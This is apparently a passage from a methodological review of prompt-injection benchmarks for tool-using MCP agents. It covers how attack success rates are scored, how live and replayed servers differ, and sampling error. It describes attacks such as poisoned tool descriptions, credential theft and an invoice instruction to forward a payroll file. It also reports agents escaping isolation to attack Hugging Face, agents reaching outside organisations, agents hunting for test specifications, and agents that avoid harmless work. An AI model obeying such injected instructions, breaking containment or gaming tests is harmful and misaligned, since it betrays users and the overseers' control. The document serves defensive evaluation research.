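| **Task passed** | The agent looks up the right share price and does nothing else | The agent looks up the right share price but also copies secret settings into a startup file |
| **Task failed** | The agent refuses to use any tool, or makes an ordinary mistake | The agent looks up the wrong company |

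The compromise in the top right cell is hidden because the user gets a correct answer and has no obvious reason to look for damage. A test that recorded only whether the attack succeeded would score this run the same as the one with the wrong share price, which the user might notice.

The bottom left cell includes very different behaviours. The agent may have recognised the attack, or it may have chosen the wrong tool before the attack could take effect. The task checker also examines the answer's format, so a run can fall in this cell because the agent formatted a correct answer wrongly.

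The TSR and ASR alone don't show how many runs are in each cell. o4-mini passed 52 of the 245 tasks and 118 attacks succeeded, so the number of hidden compromises could be anywhere from 0 to 52. In at least 75 runs (245 − 52 − 118), both the task and the attack failed.

A successful disruption attack usually makes the task fail, so hidden compromises should come mainly from stealth attacks. In MCP-SafetyBench, disruption attacks succeeded 49.06% of the time on average and stealth attacks 32.05%. Zong and colleagues suggest that direct interference is harder to resist. Stealth attacks may still be the greater concern for users, because a correct answer can conceal them.

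### Attacks in runs that complete the task

To find out how often apparently successful work conceals an attack, researchers can calculate the ASR among completed tasks:

ASR among completed tasks = runs with both a completed task and a successful attack / all runs with a completed task.

Jin and colleagues examined this overlap in SkillSafetyBench by running OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on 60 cases, with and without attacks. The agent fully completed 50.0% of tasks without attacks and 31.7% with them. Some attacks succeeded even when the agent fully completed the task, so task failure alone doesn't explain its unsafe behaviour.

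The overall rates may not be enough to estimate how often an agent completes a task and the attack also succeeds. Across the whole benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 42.6% of tasks, and 41.8% of attacks succeeded. If both rates cover the same runs, the ASR among completed tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The range is much narrower when an agent completes nearly every task. Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw completed 97.1% of the tasks in *HarnessRisk*, and 80.9% of attacks succeeded, so under the same assumption its ASR among completed tasks must be between 80% and 83%.

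This measure is useful to someone who already relies on an agent and wants to know how much to trust its finished work. It is less suited to ranking agents, because each agent completes a different set of tasks. A weak agent may complete only the short ones, which give an attacker fewer opportunities. Comparing agents only on tasks they all completed would reduce this problem but leave fewer cases.

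### One score for safety and usefulness

Zhang and colleagues combine task completion and attack resistance in a single score, Net Resilient Performance (NRP):

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR).

Performance under attack (PUA) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack. GPT-5 had a PUA of 84.33% and an ASR of 37.17%, so its NRP was 0.8433 × 0.6283 = 52.99%, the highest of the ten models.

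An agent that refuses all work gets an NRP of zero, however safe it is. The score can also show when a defence prevents too much useful work. With Jing and colleagues' guard model, GPT-5's ASR fell from 37.17% to 33.35%, but its PUA fell from 84.33% to 70.11%. Its NRP dropped to 46.73%, which suggests that the small gain in safety wasn't worth the lost work.

But two very different agents can get almost the same NRP.

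| Model | PUA | ASR | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.10% | 19.74% | 27.37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.15% | 47.23% | 26.99% |

Qwen3 8B completed 50% more tasks but was more than twice as vulnerable. It might be the better choice for summarising public research papers, where an attack can do little damage, but the lower ASR matters more for an agent with access to a company's payments. NRP weighs task completion against ASR in the same way for both uses.

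The formula gives the share of runs that are both completed and safe only if completing the task and resisting the attack are statistically independent. In MSB's unneeded-parameter attack, a tool has a parameter for the model's name, and an agent that doesn't provide it may be unable to use the tool. Llama 3.1 8B completed 46.25% of these tasks, and the attack also succeeded 46.25% of the time. If these were the same runs, as seems likely, no run was both completed and safe, yet the NRP is 24.86%. Counting the runs that satisfy both conditions would avoid this problem.

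Zhang and colleagues count a task as completed if the agent called the genuine tools that the task requires. An agent that searches for the right papers and then summarises them badly still gets credit.

The two published averages also cover different attacks. In four of MSB's 12 attack types, the malicious tool never does its proper job, so the agent can't complete the task. MSB leaves these four types out of the PUA average but keeps them in the ASR average. In one example, MSB recommends Llama 3.3 70B over GPT-4o-mini because its NRP is higher (32.55% against 29.82%). If both averages covered only the other eight types, NRP would be about 35.5% for Llama and 40.0% for GPT-4o-mini, which would reverse the recommendation. Neither calculation is clearly better, since the eight-type version omits some of the attacks to which GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable.

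### A wrong ticker and a stolen password

Most of these benchmarks count every successful attack equally. In MCP-SafetyBench, looking up the wrong stock and revealing a password each add one to the total. To show how much this can matter, the table compares two models on the cases in which an attacker changes a value in a tool call, such as a stock ticker, and those in which the user tries to obtain credentials.

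| Model | Changed values (18 cases) | Credential theft (9 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 6 |

With equal counting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems slightly safer on these 27 cases. A severity-weighted ASR would instead be

Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is 1 if attack *i* succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the weight for the harm it causes. If a stolen credential counts ten times as much as a changed value, Claude's rate is 50/108, or 46%, and Gemini's is 15/108, or 14%. The order changes as soon as a credential counts for more than 1.25 changed values.

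MSB's results also depend on which attack types are counted. Three of its 12 types reveal only the language model's name, but they make up a quarter of the average. Without them, the average attack success rate (ASR) falls from 40.35% to 34.6%. GPT-5's ASR falls from 37.17% to 20.7%, and GPT-5 moves from fifth to third safest of the ten models.

The kinds of attack that succeed most often may be less serious. In SkillSafetyBench, attacks that used misleading examples, summaries and similar material succeeded 58.7% of the time on average. Attacks that took over the software running the agent's work succeeded only 19.2% of the time, but Jin and colleagues point out that they can have grave consequences. They report a separate rate for each of their six kinds of risk, so readers don't have to rely on the overall average.

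Severity is hard to capture with fixed weights because it depends on the situation. A wrong stock ticker is a minor nuisance in a school project but could be expensive if the agent then buys shares. A stolen password may be worthless if it belongs to an empty test account. Any fixed set of weights therefore reflects one view of how people will use the agent.

A benchmark can avoid choosing weights by counting only serious harm, as Gray Swan's IPI benchmark does, or by reporting each kind of harm separately. Separate rates let a bank and a school apply their own priorities to the same results. They also require enough cases of each kind, because with nine credential-theft cases, one more theft raises the rate by 11 percentage points.

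## Real, live and replayed servers

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on what receives the agent's tool calls, as well as on the scoring rule. When the agent in the invoice example sends its message, the call could reach a working email account, a fake mailbox on the researcher's computer, or a program that returns a stored reply. The same server code could run in all three tests, and a paper could describe each test as using a real server.

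### Four things that "real" can mean

| What the benchmark uses | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Real server code | The tool names, descriptions, parameters and bugs that users would meet | Realistic data and accounts, unless the researchers supply them |
| A live outside service | Current data, usage limits, outages and the service's own defences | Repeatability, and safety for other people |
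| A sandboxed copy | Actions that change something, without harming outsiders | Other users, current content and defences that only the real service has |
| Recorded responses | Genuine content that is identical in every run | Answers to any call that the recording doesn't contain |

The kind of server a test needs depends on what the test measures. MCPTox needs only genuine tool descriptions because it scores only the model's call. A test that measures the call's effects also needs a service that responds realistically. The mock services in *HarnessRisk* may, for example, accept a payment that a real bank would stop.

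A single benchmark can mix several kinds of server. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supplied the ordinary tasks that MCP-SafetyBench later adapted. Its 231 tasks use 11 servers with 133 tools. The Yahoo Finance server supplies live market data, so an outage at Yahoo would disrupt only the tasks that use it. The GitHub server works on repositories that an outside company hosts. The Blender server controls a 3D design program that researchers can run themselves, and the calculator server needs no outside service.

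### Checking answers that change

Live data makes scoring harder because correct answers soon go out of date. Luo and colleagues wrote 84 automatic checkers for their tasks. Four check the format of the answer, and 32 compare it with a fixed value, such as a historical share price. The other 48 look up the correct value, such as the current share price, at the time of scoring. They preferred this to using an AI judge, whose knowledge doesn't include current prices.

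When the checker fetches the correct answer after the agent has responded, an agent may correctly report a price at 10:00 and still fail because the price has since changed, unless the checker allows a margin. The checker also needs the service to be working, so an outage can affect both the agent and its score.

The researchers replaced any task that models could solve consistently within five tries, so low success rates are partly by design. GPT-5 did best, completing 43.72% of tasks.

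### How deterministic is MCP-SafetyBench?

Zong and colleagues kept these checkers for the user's tasks and added their own for the attacks. They describe the evaluation as deterministic, which is only partly true. In symbols, a run and its two verdicts are

R = f(M, w, ε), y_attack = E_attack(R), y_task = E_task(R, w′),

where R is the log of the run, M is the tested agent, w is the state of the outside services during the run, ε stands for the random choices in the model's output, and w′ is the state of the services at the time of scoring.

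Given the same log, an attack checker always returns the same result, but a task checker that fetches a current value may not, because w′ has changed. A new run also produces a new log, because w and ε change. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which means that a model picks each next word with the probability it has calculated for that word. At a temperature near 0, it would almost always pick the most likely word.

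Time and step limits can also decide the result. In MCP-SafetyBench, a call fails after 60 seconds and a run ends after 20 agent steps. If the attacker's instruction is in a web search result and the search times out, the agent never reads the instruction and the attack fails. The attack also fails if the agent uses up its 20 steps before it calls the poisoned tool. The benchmark labels each attack only as a success or a failure, so in both cases the agent seems to have resisted.

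If such problems prevent the attack in a share *d* of runs, and it succeeds at a rate α in the others, then

observed ASR = (1 − *d*)α.

With α = 40% and *d* = 25%, the observed ASR is 30%, while an equally vulnerable model tested on a day without problems would score 40%. With 245 cases per model, this 10-point difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02, treating the runs as independent).

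An outage can also make an attack more likely to succeed. If a tool-redirection attack uses maintenance as its pretext and the real service happens to be down, the agent has good reason to believe the pretext.

It is hard to tell afterwards why a run failed. In MCP-SafetyBench's web-search domain, GPT-4o completed 2 of 53 tasks and 7 of 53 attacks succeeded, so in at least 44 runs both the task and the attack failed. GPT-4o may have ignored the attacks or used the tools badly, or its searches may have failed. The search service must have worked during at least some of the tests, because o4-mini completed 13 of the same tasks and 21 attacks against o4-mini succeeded.

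### Recording live runs and replaying them

Researchers encountered these problems before MCP existed. Early benchmarks such as ToolBench called real web services, whose addresses often changed or stopped working. In 2024, StableToolBench, by Zhicheng Guo and colleagues, addressed this with a virtual server that stores responses and returns them in later tests.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, extend this idea from single calls to whole runs. Their software builds and scores a task in five steps:

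1. A language model reads the servers' tool lists and writes a realistic user goal.
2. An "explorer" agent pursues the goal on the live servers, while the software records its calls and their results.
3. A model from a different family turns a successful run into a task. It lists the required effects, any forbidden effects, and any order in which effects must occur.
4. The software checks whether the recorded run produces every required effect, and discards the task if it doesn't.
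5. The tested agents attempt the task using the recorded responses.

In one task, the user wants to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google. One required effect is a call to either of two tools that retrieves a year of price history. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, but this task requires the agent's closing message to contain words such as "earnings".

The main test covers 24 models and 750 tasks on 121 servers, and it mostly measures capability. A task counts as solved only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any model. Across all models, the success rate fell from 39% on tasks that need one or two tools to 13% on tasks that need five or more.

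Of the 750 tasks, 104 are faulty because their recorded runs don't produce all the required effects. The researchers made these tasks before they enforced the check in step 4. Leaving them out raises every model's score by about six points without changing the ranking.

The scorer is also strict. Human reviewers checked the results of one model and agreed with 94.9% of the passes, but they would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the scorer failed. This strictness makes agents look less capable than they are, but in a safety test, being equally strict about recognising unsafe effects would make them look too safe.

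The benchmark comes closest to testing safety when it checks for forbidden effects. In one category of tasks, for example, the user asks only for information, but the server also has tools that delete or overwrite things. Agents used a forbidden tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs in which one was available (0.9%). Nobody was trying to induce these calls, so the rate measures accidental use.

Agents also rarely confused servers by accident. They called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs, although half of the extra tools had the same names as tools on other servers. In MCP-SafetyBench, attacks using malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones succeeded about half the time. The two tests use different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that a similar name alone doesn't explain the attack's success.

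### How quickly live responses drift

Kamiński and colleagues tested how fast the recordings go out of date by repeating the calls from 246 recorded runs against the live servers. No language model took part, so any difference came from the servers. Of the 938 calls they could classify, 33% returned the same result, 67% returned a different one, and 0.4% failed because of an identifiable change, such as a new parameter or missing data. The table shows some of the 12 domains.

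| Domain | Calls | Same result | Different result | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| All 12 domains | 938 | 33% | 67% | 0.4% |

These rates exclude another 320 calls that failed without a clear cause. If all of them were permanent failures, the broken share would be 26%. The overall figures also depend on the mix of domains. Law and compliance makes up almost half of the calls, largely from one publisher's servers. Without that domain, about 38% of results would be unchanged.

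A change in a tool's results doesn't always affect a safety test. For example, a different share price has no bearing on whether an agent leaks a password. But if an attack depends on a particular web page or document, a small edit to it can make the attack impossible. The study excluded servers that can change data, to avoid side effects, so it didn't measure drift in the tools that can do the most damage.

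### What a recording can hide

Replay gives every model the same environment, but the software returns a stored result only if the agent's call is similar enough to one the explorer made. Any other call returns an error. Kamiński and colleagues accept that some agents will fail as a result, even though they have found a valid new solution. Even a tool that the task lists as an acceptable alternative may return an error if the explorer never used it.

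In a safety test, the routes missing from a recording may be the harmful ones. Suppose the recording of the invoice task covers a search, opening the invoice and messaging accounting. A planted instruction then leads the agent to try to look through the payroll folder and send a file to a stranger. The recording has no entry for that folder, so the agent gets an error and may go back to the invoice. A scorer that checks for a stolen file would mark this run as safe, although the agent might have sent the file on a live server.

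If an attack changes one detail in a long call, the software might also treat the call as a match for the harmless original and return the original's result. The log would still contain the changed detail, but the agent would continue with a result that the real server would not have given.

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the attacker's intended route as well as the safe one. This works for fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker or an unusual mistake can still lead the agent to make a call that has no recorded response. A test could flag that call instead of counting the run as safe. Researchers could also replay responses only for calls that read data and send all other calls to a sandbox, where the agent could delete a file or send a message without a recording of that action.

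### When developers update the servers

Servers' tools change over time, as does their data. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the version histories of 515 published servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. It also tested the availability of 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that could be reached fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

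One study set out to measure how server updates affect agents, but old versions often no longer ran because of dead links and changed software. It instead used a language model to edit the code of 123 working servers, making 11 kinds of change based on real version histories. For example, a tool that finds train tickets gained a minimum-price parameter and a longer description. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and changed servers. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools had little effect.

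These percentages come from simulated updates to servers that need no access keys, so they may not apply to a company's private systems. MCPEvol-Bench contains no attacks, but a server update could easily change an attack success rate. MCPTox's attacks rely on genuine tools to do the harm, so an attack fails if a developer has removed the tool it needs. A new tool that runs system commands could allow more attacks to succeed.

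A lower rate this year than last year could therefore come from a better model or a changed server. Researchers can check by retesting last year's model on the current servers, if that model is still available. If its rate has fallen too, changes in the servers or their data probably explain part of the drop.

### Harm to people outside the test

On a live service, a successful attack can do real harm. The agent may email a file to a real stranger, and other people's agents may read an attack that researchers put on a public web page. Even harmless tests can burden a service. In an early test, Kamiński and colleagues sent so many requests to Wikipedia at once that Wikipedia limited their access, and they lost nine of ten runs. They now send requests to each server one at a time and require a sandbox for every server that can change data.

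Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that live tests of agents that do security work sacrifice both safety and repeatability. They suggest combining a stable set of tasks, which allows comparisons between years, with a smaller live set that changes over time and shows whether agents can handle current problems.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

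The European Commission has since asked AI developers how they contain their models, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

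Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment must be more secure than the system the agent is supposed to attack, because the agent may otherwise find it easier to break the test than to do the task. They recommend keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and hiding canaries in places an honest agent has no reason to visit. If a canary turns up in the agent's output, researchers know that the agent has left the intended area and that its score is unreliable. Most of the benchmarks described here assign office work or research rather than hacking, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can still reach systems outside its task.

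### What others need to repeat the test

No one can restore last year's internet, but researchers can record enough for others to repeat the procedure and explain a different result. A report on a live or replayed test should include:

- the versions of the model, agent program and servers, with a copy of every tool description
- the date and time of each run, and the values that the checkers fetched
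- every timeout, failed call and run that reached the step limit, and whether the agent had already received the attack
- the number of repeats, the result of each one, and whether they took place on the same day

Reporting a server's version number isn't enough, since developers can change tool descriptions without updating it. The report also has to specify how the host presents tools to the model. In a test by Kamiński and colleagues on 150 tasks, the model MiniMax M3 solved 44.0% when given a small set of tools that included all the ones it needed. It solved 36.0% with all 1,168 tools in its context, and 24.0% when a search program chose eight tools for it. How the host presents tools also determines whether a poisoned description reaches the model.

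When a benchmark uses live web search, the agent may find the benchmark itself online. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite agents that realised during a long web-research test that they were being tested, and searched for the test's specification. Agents are more likely to find answers online as people publish more about a benchmark, so the date of a test matters.

A record of failures lets readers calculate how much those failures could have changed the ASR. In the earlier example, a benchmark has 245 cases and a true ASR of 40%, but outages prevent 61 of the attacks. The other 184 runs contain about 74 successful attacks, so the published rate is 74 of 245, or 30%. If all 61 disrupted attacks had succeeded, the rate would have been 55%. Leaving out the disrupted runs gives 74 of 184, or 40%, which is correct only if the outages were unrelated to how vulnerable the agent was. They may be related,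 because an agent that makes more calls has more chances to encounter an attack and to hit a timeout.

Repeated runs measure different things depending on when they take place. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9% of single attempts on DynamicMCPBench. If its three attempts at each task had been independent, it would have succeeded in all three on about 20% of tasks (0.589³). It actually did so on 51.2%, so it mostly solved the same tasks each time. Repeating a replayed test therefore shows how much the model's own randomness affects its results, while testing more tasks is a better way to measure its general ability.

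On live servers, a single outage may affect all three runs if they take place in the same hour. Running them on different days also shows how changes in the data affect the results. Alternating between models during the test makes it less likely that an outage affects only one of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result and the variation between runs as well as the average.

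## What a low attack success rate shows

Some recent models have very low attack success rates (ASRs). In Shaikh and Montaruli's test of poisoned tool descriptions, for example, only 0.4% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded. A low ASR is most reassuring if the model recognised the attacks and kept to the user's request, but it can have other causes.

Suppose an invoice contains an instruction for an agent to forward the payroll file to an outsider, and the agent doesn't send the file. The table lists possible reasons, each with a further test that could support it or rule it out.

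| Reason | What happened | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | The agent treated the line as part of the invoice, not as an instruction | Stronger attacks, including ones that adapt |
| Inability | It never opened the invoice, or couldn't find the payroll file | The user honestly asks for the same action |
| General refusal | It avoids sending any file | Harmless requests involving similar files |
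| Restrictive harness | The host didn't let it send files | The same model in another harness |
| Wording | The line or a tool's name sounded dangerous | The same attack with different wording |
| Recognition of the test | It concluded that the mailbox was artificial | The same attack with fewer signs of a test |

### How much could be chance?

The overall results of MCP-SafetyBench show how large sampling error can be. The table gives these results for all 13 models that Zong and colleagues tested on the benchmark's 245 cases. The task success rates (TSRs) come from the same runs, in which the agents were under attack.

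| Model | ASR | TSR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29.80% | 10.20% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 31.43% | 10.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.06% | 15.10% |
| GPT-5 | 37.55% | 15.92% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.55% | 14.29% |
| Grok-4 | 40.41% | 15.92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.82% | 19.59% |
| GPT-4o | 42.04% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.45% | 9.80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.86% | 18.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.31% | 15.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.94% | 20.41% |
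| o4-mini | 48.16% | 21.22% |

For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

An attack success rate of 40% measured on 245 cases has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. Running each case three times, as Zong and colleagues did, reduces the effect of randomness in the models' outputs but doesn't add new cases.

The margin for a difference between two models is wider, at almost ±9 points if their results are independent. By this standard, Qwen3-235B did better than the eight models with rates above 40%, but its lead over GPT-5, Kimi K2 and the two Claude models could be due to chance. A case-by-case comparison might be more precise, since all the models faced the same attacks. Although Qwen3-235B had the lowest overall rate, it failed six of the eight data-tampering cases, more than any other model.

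Zong and colleagues report much wider intervals, such as 23% to 63% for GPT-4.1's ASR. They calculated these from each model's five domain averages, so the intervals mainly reflect how much results differ between domains such as web search and finance. Five averages are too few for this method to work well. For example, GPT-5's interval for task success starts at −2.45%, but a success rate can't be negative.

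A measured rate of 0% also has a margin of error. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is 1.2% for 245 cases and 14% for 20 cases, and many attack types have fewer than 20 cases.

These margins don't account for how researchers chose and scored the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with systematic mismeasurement, which they distinguish from sampling variation. Testing more cases reduces sampling variation, but it doesn't help if, for example, the agents were unable to carry out the attacks.

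The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. *MCPShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for MCP agents, tests six models on 18 of the benchmark's malicious servers, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its results can't be used to update the table because it defines the ASR as the share of malicious servers that cause harm, while the table uses the share of cases.

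### Are more useful agents less safe?

Zong and colleagues report a trade-off between safety and usefulness, in which models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. Across the 13 models, the correlation between task success and defence success (100% minus the ASR) was *r* = −0.572 (*p* = 0.041). They suggest that developers train capable models to carry out instructions precisely, which makes them more likely to follow malicious ones too.

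With only 13 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.85 to −0.03, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. Removing just o4-mini weakens the correlation to −0.47, and it is no longer statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.12).

Much of the correlation comes from the web search domain. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation is −0.80 there and between −0.23 and −0.30 in each of the other four domains. Without web search, the overall correlation is −0.43 (*p* ≈ 0.14).

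In web search, GPT-4o completed only two of the 53 tasks and GPT-4.1 only one. Attacks succeeded against them in seven and eight cases, respectively, the lowest numbers of any model. In the other domains, attacks succeeded against each of them in 96 of 192 cases, just behind o4-mini with 97, so they were clearly not resistant in general. They may have had trouble with the search tools and never reached the point where the attacks could work. The domains also contain different attacks, which could explain part of the contrast.

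The TSR is a poor measure of ability because nearly half of the attacks are meant to make the task fail. When one of these attacks succeeds, it lowers the model's TSR and raises its ASR, so safer models should tend to have higher TSRs. This effect can't have produced the reported trade-off, and may have hidden part of it. Task success without attacks would be a better measure, and on that GPT-5 scores far higher than GPT-4o (45.9% against 16.8%), yet its ASR is lower.

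In a separate experiment, Zong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 more servers for the 53 finance tasks. With four servers instead of two, it completed 16 tasks instead of 13, and 25 attacks succeeded instead of 23. They conclude that more servers improve task success and increase risk, but differences this small could be due to chance.

Another apparent trade-off disappeared when researchers added more models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ability to recognise safe behaviour in records of other agents' work with their own safety on AgentHarm, where users openly ask for harm. The rank correlation was −0.64 for seven models and +0.02 for 18. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

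A second correlation in their study also weakened, although less clearly. Among 21 models, those with more factual and scientific knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44 in that group and −0.16 among 40 models. MCP-SafetyBench's trade-off could also shrink or disappear with more models, or it could hold up.

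### When an agent fails before the attack can work

Let *q* be the share of runs in which an agent gets far enough for the attack to work, and *v* the share of those runs in which the attack succeeds. Then

ASR = *q* × *v*.

If one agent reaches the attack 90% of the time and falls for 40% of the attacks it reaches, its attack success rate (ASR) is 36%. A weaker agent that reaches the attack 50% of the time and falls for 60% has an ASR of 30%. The weaker agent looks safer, but its ASR would rise if it got better at using tools.

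Zong and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why finance has the highest average ASR, 46.59%. They suggest that agents complete more tasks there, so their runs are longer and give attacks more chances to succeed. But repository management has the lowest average TSR (5.91%) and an ASR of 41.62%. An agent can evidently do harm even when it is bad at the task, perhaps because a poisoned description is in its context from the start.

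AgentHarm scores depend on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Among the 18 models that Wang, Han and colleagues compared, the small Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is safest. On InjecAgent, it scores only 0.32 for resisting injected instructions, close to the worst. Its AgentHarm score may therefore reflect an inability to complete the tasks more than good judgement. But low ability doesn't guarantee a good score. Mixtral 8x22B did almost as badly as Llama 3.1 8B on a test of scientific knowledge, and it shares the worst AgentHarm score, 0.24.

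Some models also give answers that the scoring software can't read. In the InjecAgent tests by Wang, Han and colleagues, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They calculated the attack success rate from valid outputs only, then recalculated it with every invalid output counted as safe, and again with every one counted as a successful attack. For the model with 38.7% valid outputs, the two recalculated rates differ by 61 percentage points.

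Attacks with more steps can fail more often for the same reason. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan suggest that combined attacks succeed less often than single ones because they require more tool use. Single attacks through malicious servers succeeded 41.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 25.9% against GPT-4.1 mini. When the prompts combined several attacks, the rates were 22.4% and 26.9%. GPT-4o therefore looks much more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 mini to single attacks but slightly less vulnerable to combined ones.

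Task failure doesn't always protect the user, though. Among the 60 attacked runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 in SkillSafetyBench, Jin and colleagues found 19 in which the agent fully completed the task. The attack succeeded in 8 of those 19 runs (42%) and in 15 of the other 41 (37%). There are too few runs to distinguish the two rates, but they give no sign that the agent was safer when it didn't fully complete the task.

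Researchers can test directly for inability by having the user ask for what the attacker wants. If an agent can't forward the payroll file even when its owner asks, its failure to forward the file for an attacker doesn't show whether its judgement is good. AgentDojo includes runs of this kind, as Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues explain in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026). Researchers could then calculate the ASR using only actions the agent has shown it can perform.

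### General refusal and restrictive harnesses

An agent that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, an assumption that researchers increasingly question. An agent can also fail to act without refusing, for example by agreeing to change a file and then leaving it as it was.

Boiling the Frog, the test in a simulated office, measures refusals and changes to files. Bisconti and colleagues ran four of their models in more than one harness. The table shows the attack success rate and how often agents changed a file in response to harmless requests.

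| Model | Harness | ASR | Files changed on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 20.5% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 70.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | Original | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes | 21.8% | 91.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenClaw | 23.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Original | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Original | 92.9% | 88.3% |
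| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Hermes | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenClaw | 91.0% | 92.3% |

GPT-5.3 Codex had a very low attack success rate in the Codex harness, but it also did almost no harmless work there. One possible cause is a permission setting, since Codex can run in a read-only mode.

The agent didn't become more selective either. In the original harness, it changed files for 91.9% of harmless requests and made unsafe changes for 23.1% of risky ones, a ratio of about four. In the Codex harness, the rates were 6.4% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 2.5, although the 2.6% represents only four unsafe changes. The 2.6% is lower than the attack success rate because it excludes two runs that the judge counted as successful attacks although the agent changed nothing.

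The results for GLM 5.1 are much better evidence of resistance. Its ASR stayed between 20.6% and 23.4% in three harnesses, while it changed files in response to at least 83% of harmless requests. The low ASR therefore wasn't due to a lack of ability or permission to edit files. However, in the original harness, all the requests to weaken human control over AI systems succeeded.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) as GLM 5.1 but did less of the harmless work. The models almost never openly refused harmless requests, so a benchmark that measured only refusals would miss this difference. Haiku also used its tools less after the first risky request in a conversation, reading 1.3 fewer files per turn than before. This could be caution, but the later requests may also have required less reading.

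Tests in which a model judges records of other agents' work can reward a similar habit. In R-Judge, a model reads such records and labels them safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a score of

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

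With π = 52.7%, this is 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Reporting how often a model correctly accepts safe records would reveal the problem, just as testing agents on harmless tasks does.

### How the wording of a test changes the result

Karamchandani and colleagues measured how much a benchmark's wording affects its ASR. They changed the names or descriptions of tools while keeping the task, the harmful action and the scoring rule the same. If *B* is the original benchmark, *T*(*B*) the reworded version and *m* the model, the effect is

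Δ = ASR(*T*(*B*), *m*) − ASR(*B*, *m*).

The study covers 28,904 runs on three benchmarks. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the agent's tool list includes malicious tools, most of which have alarming names. The researchers gave 32 of the 36 neutral names, for example changing `DNSPoisoning` to `DNSConfiguration`. MCPTox already uses neutral names such as "stone" and "fish" for its poisoned tools, so the researchers replaced those names with threatening ones. AgentDojo has no malicious tools because its attacks misuse ordinary ones, so they added threatening wording to the tool that the attack needed.

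| Benchmark | New wording | Model | Change in ASR (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | Neutral | GPT-5-mini | +11.67 | +4.44 to +19.07 |
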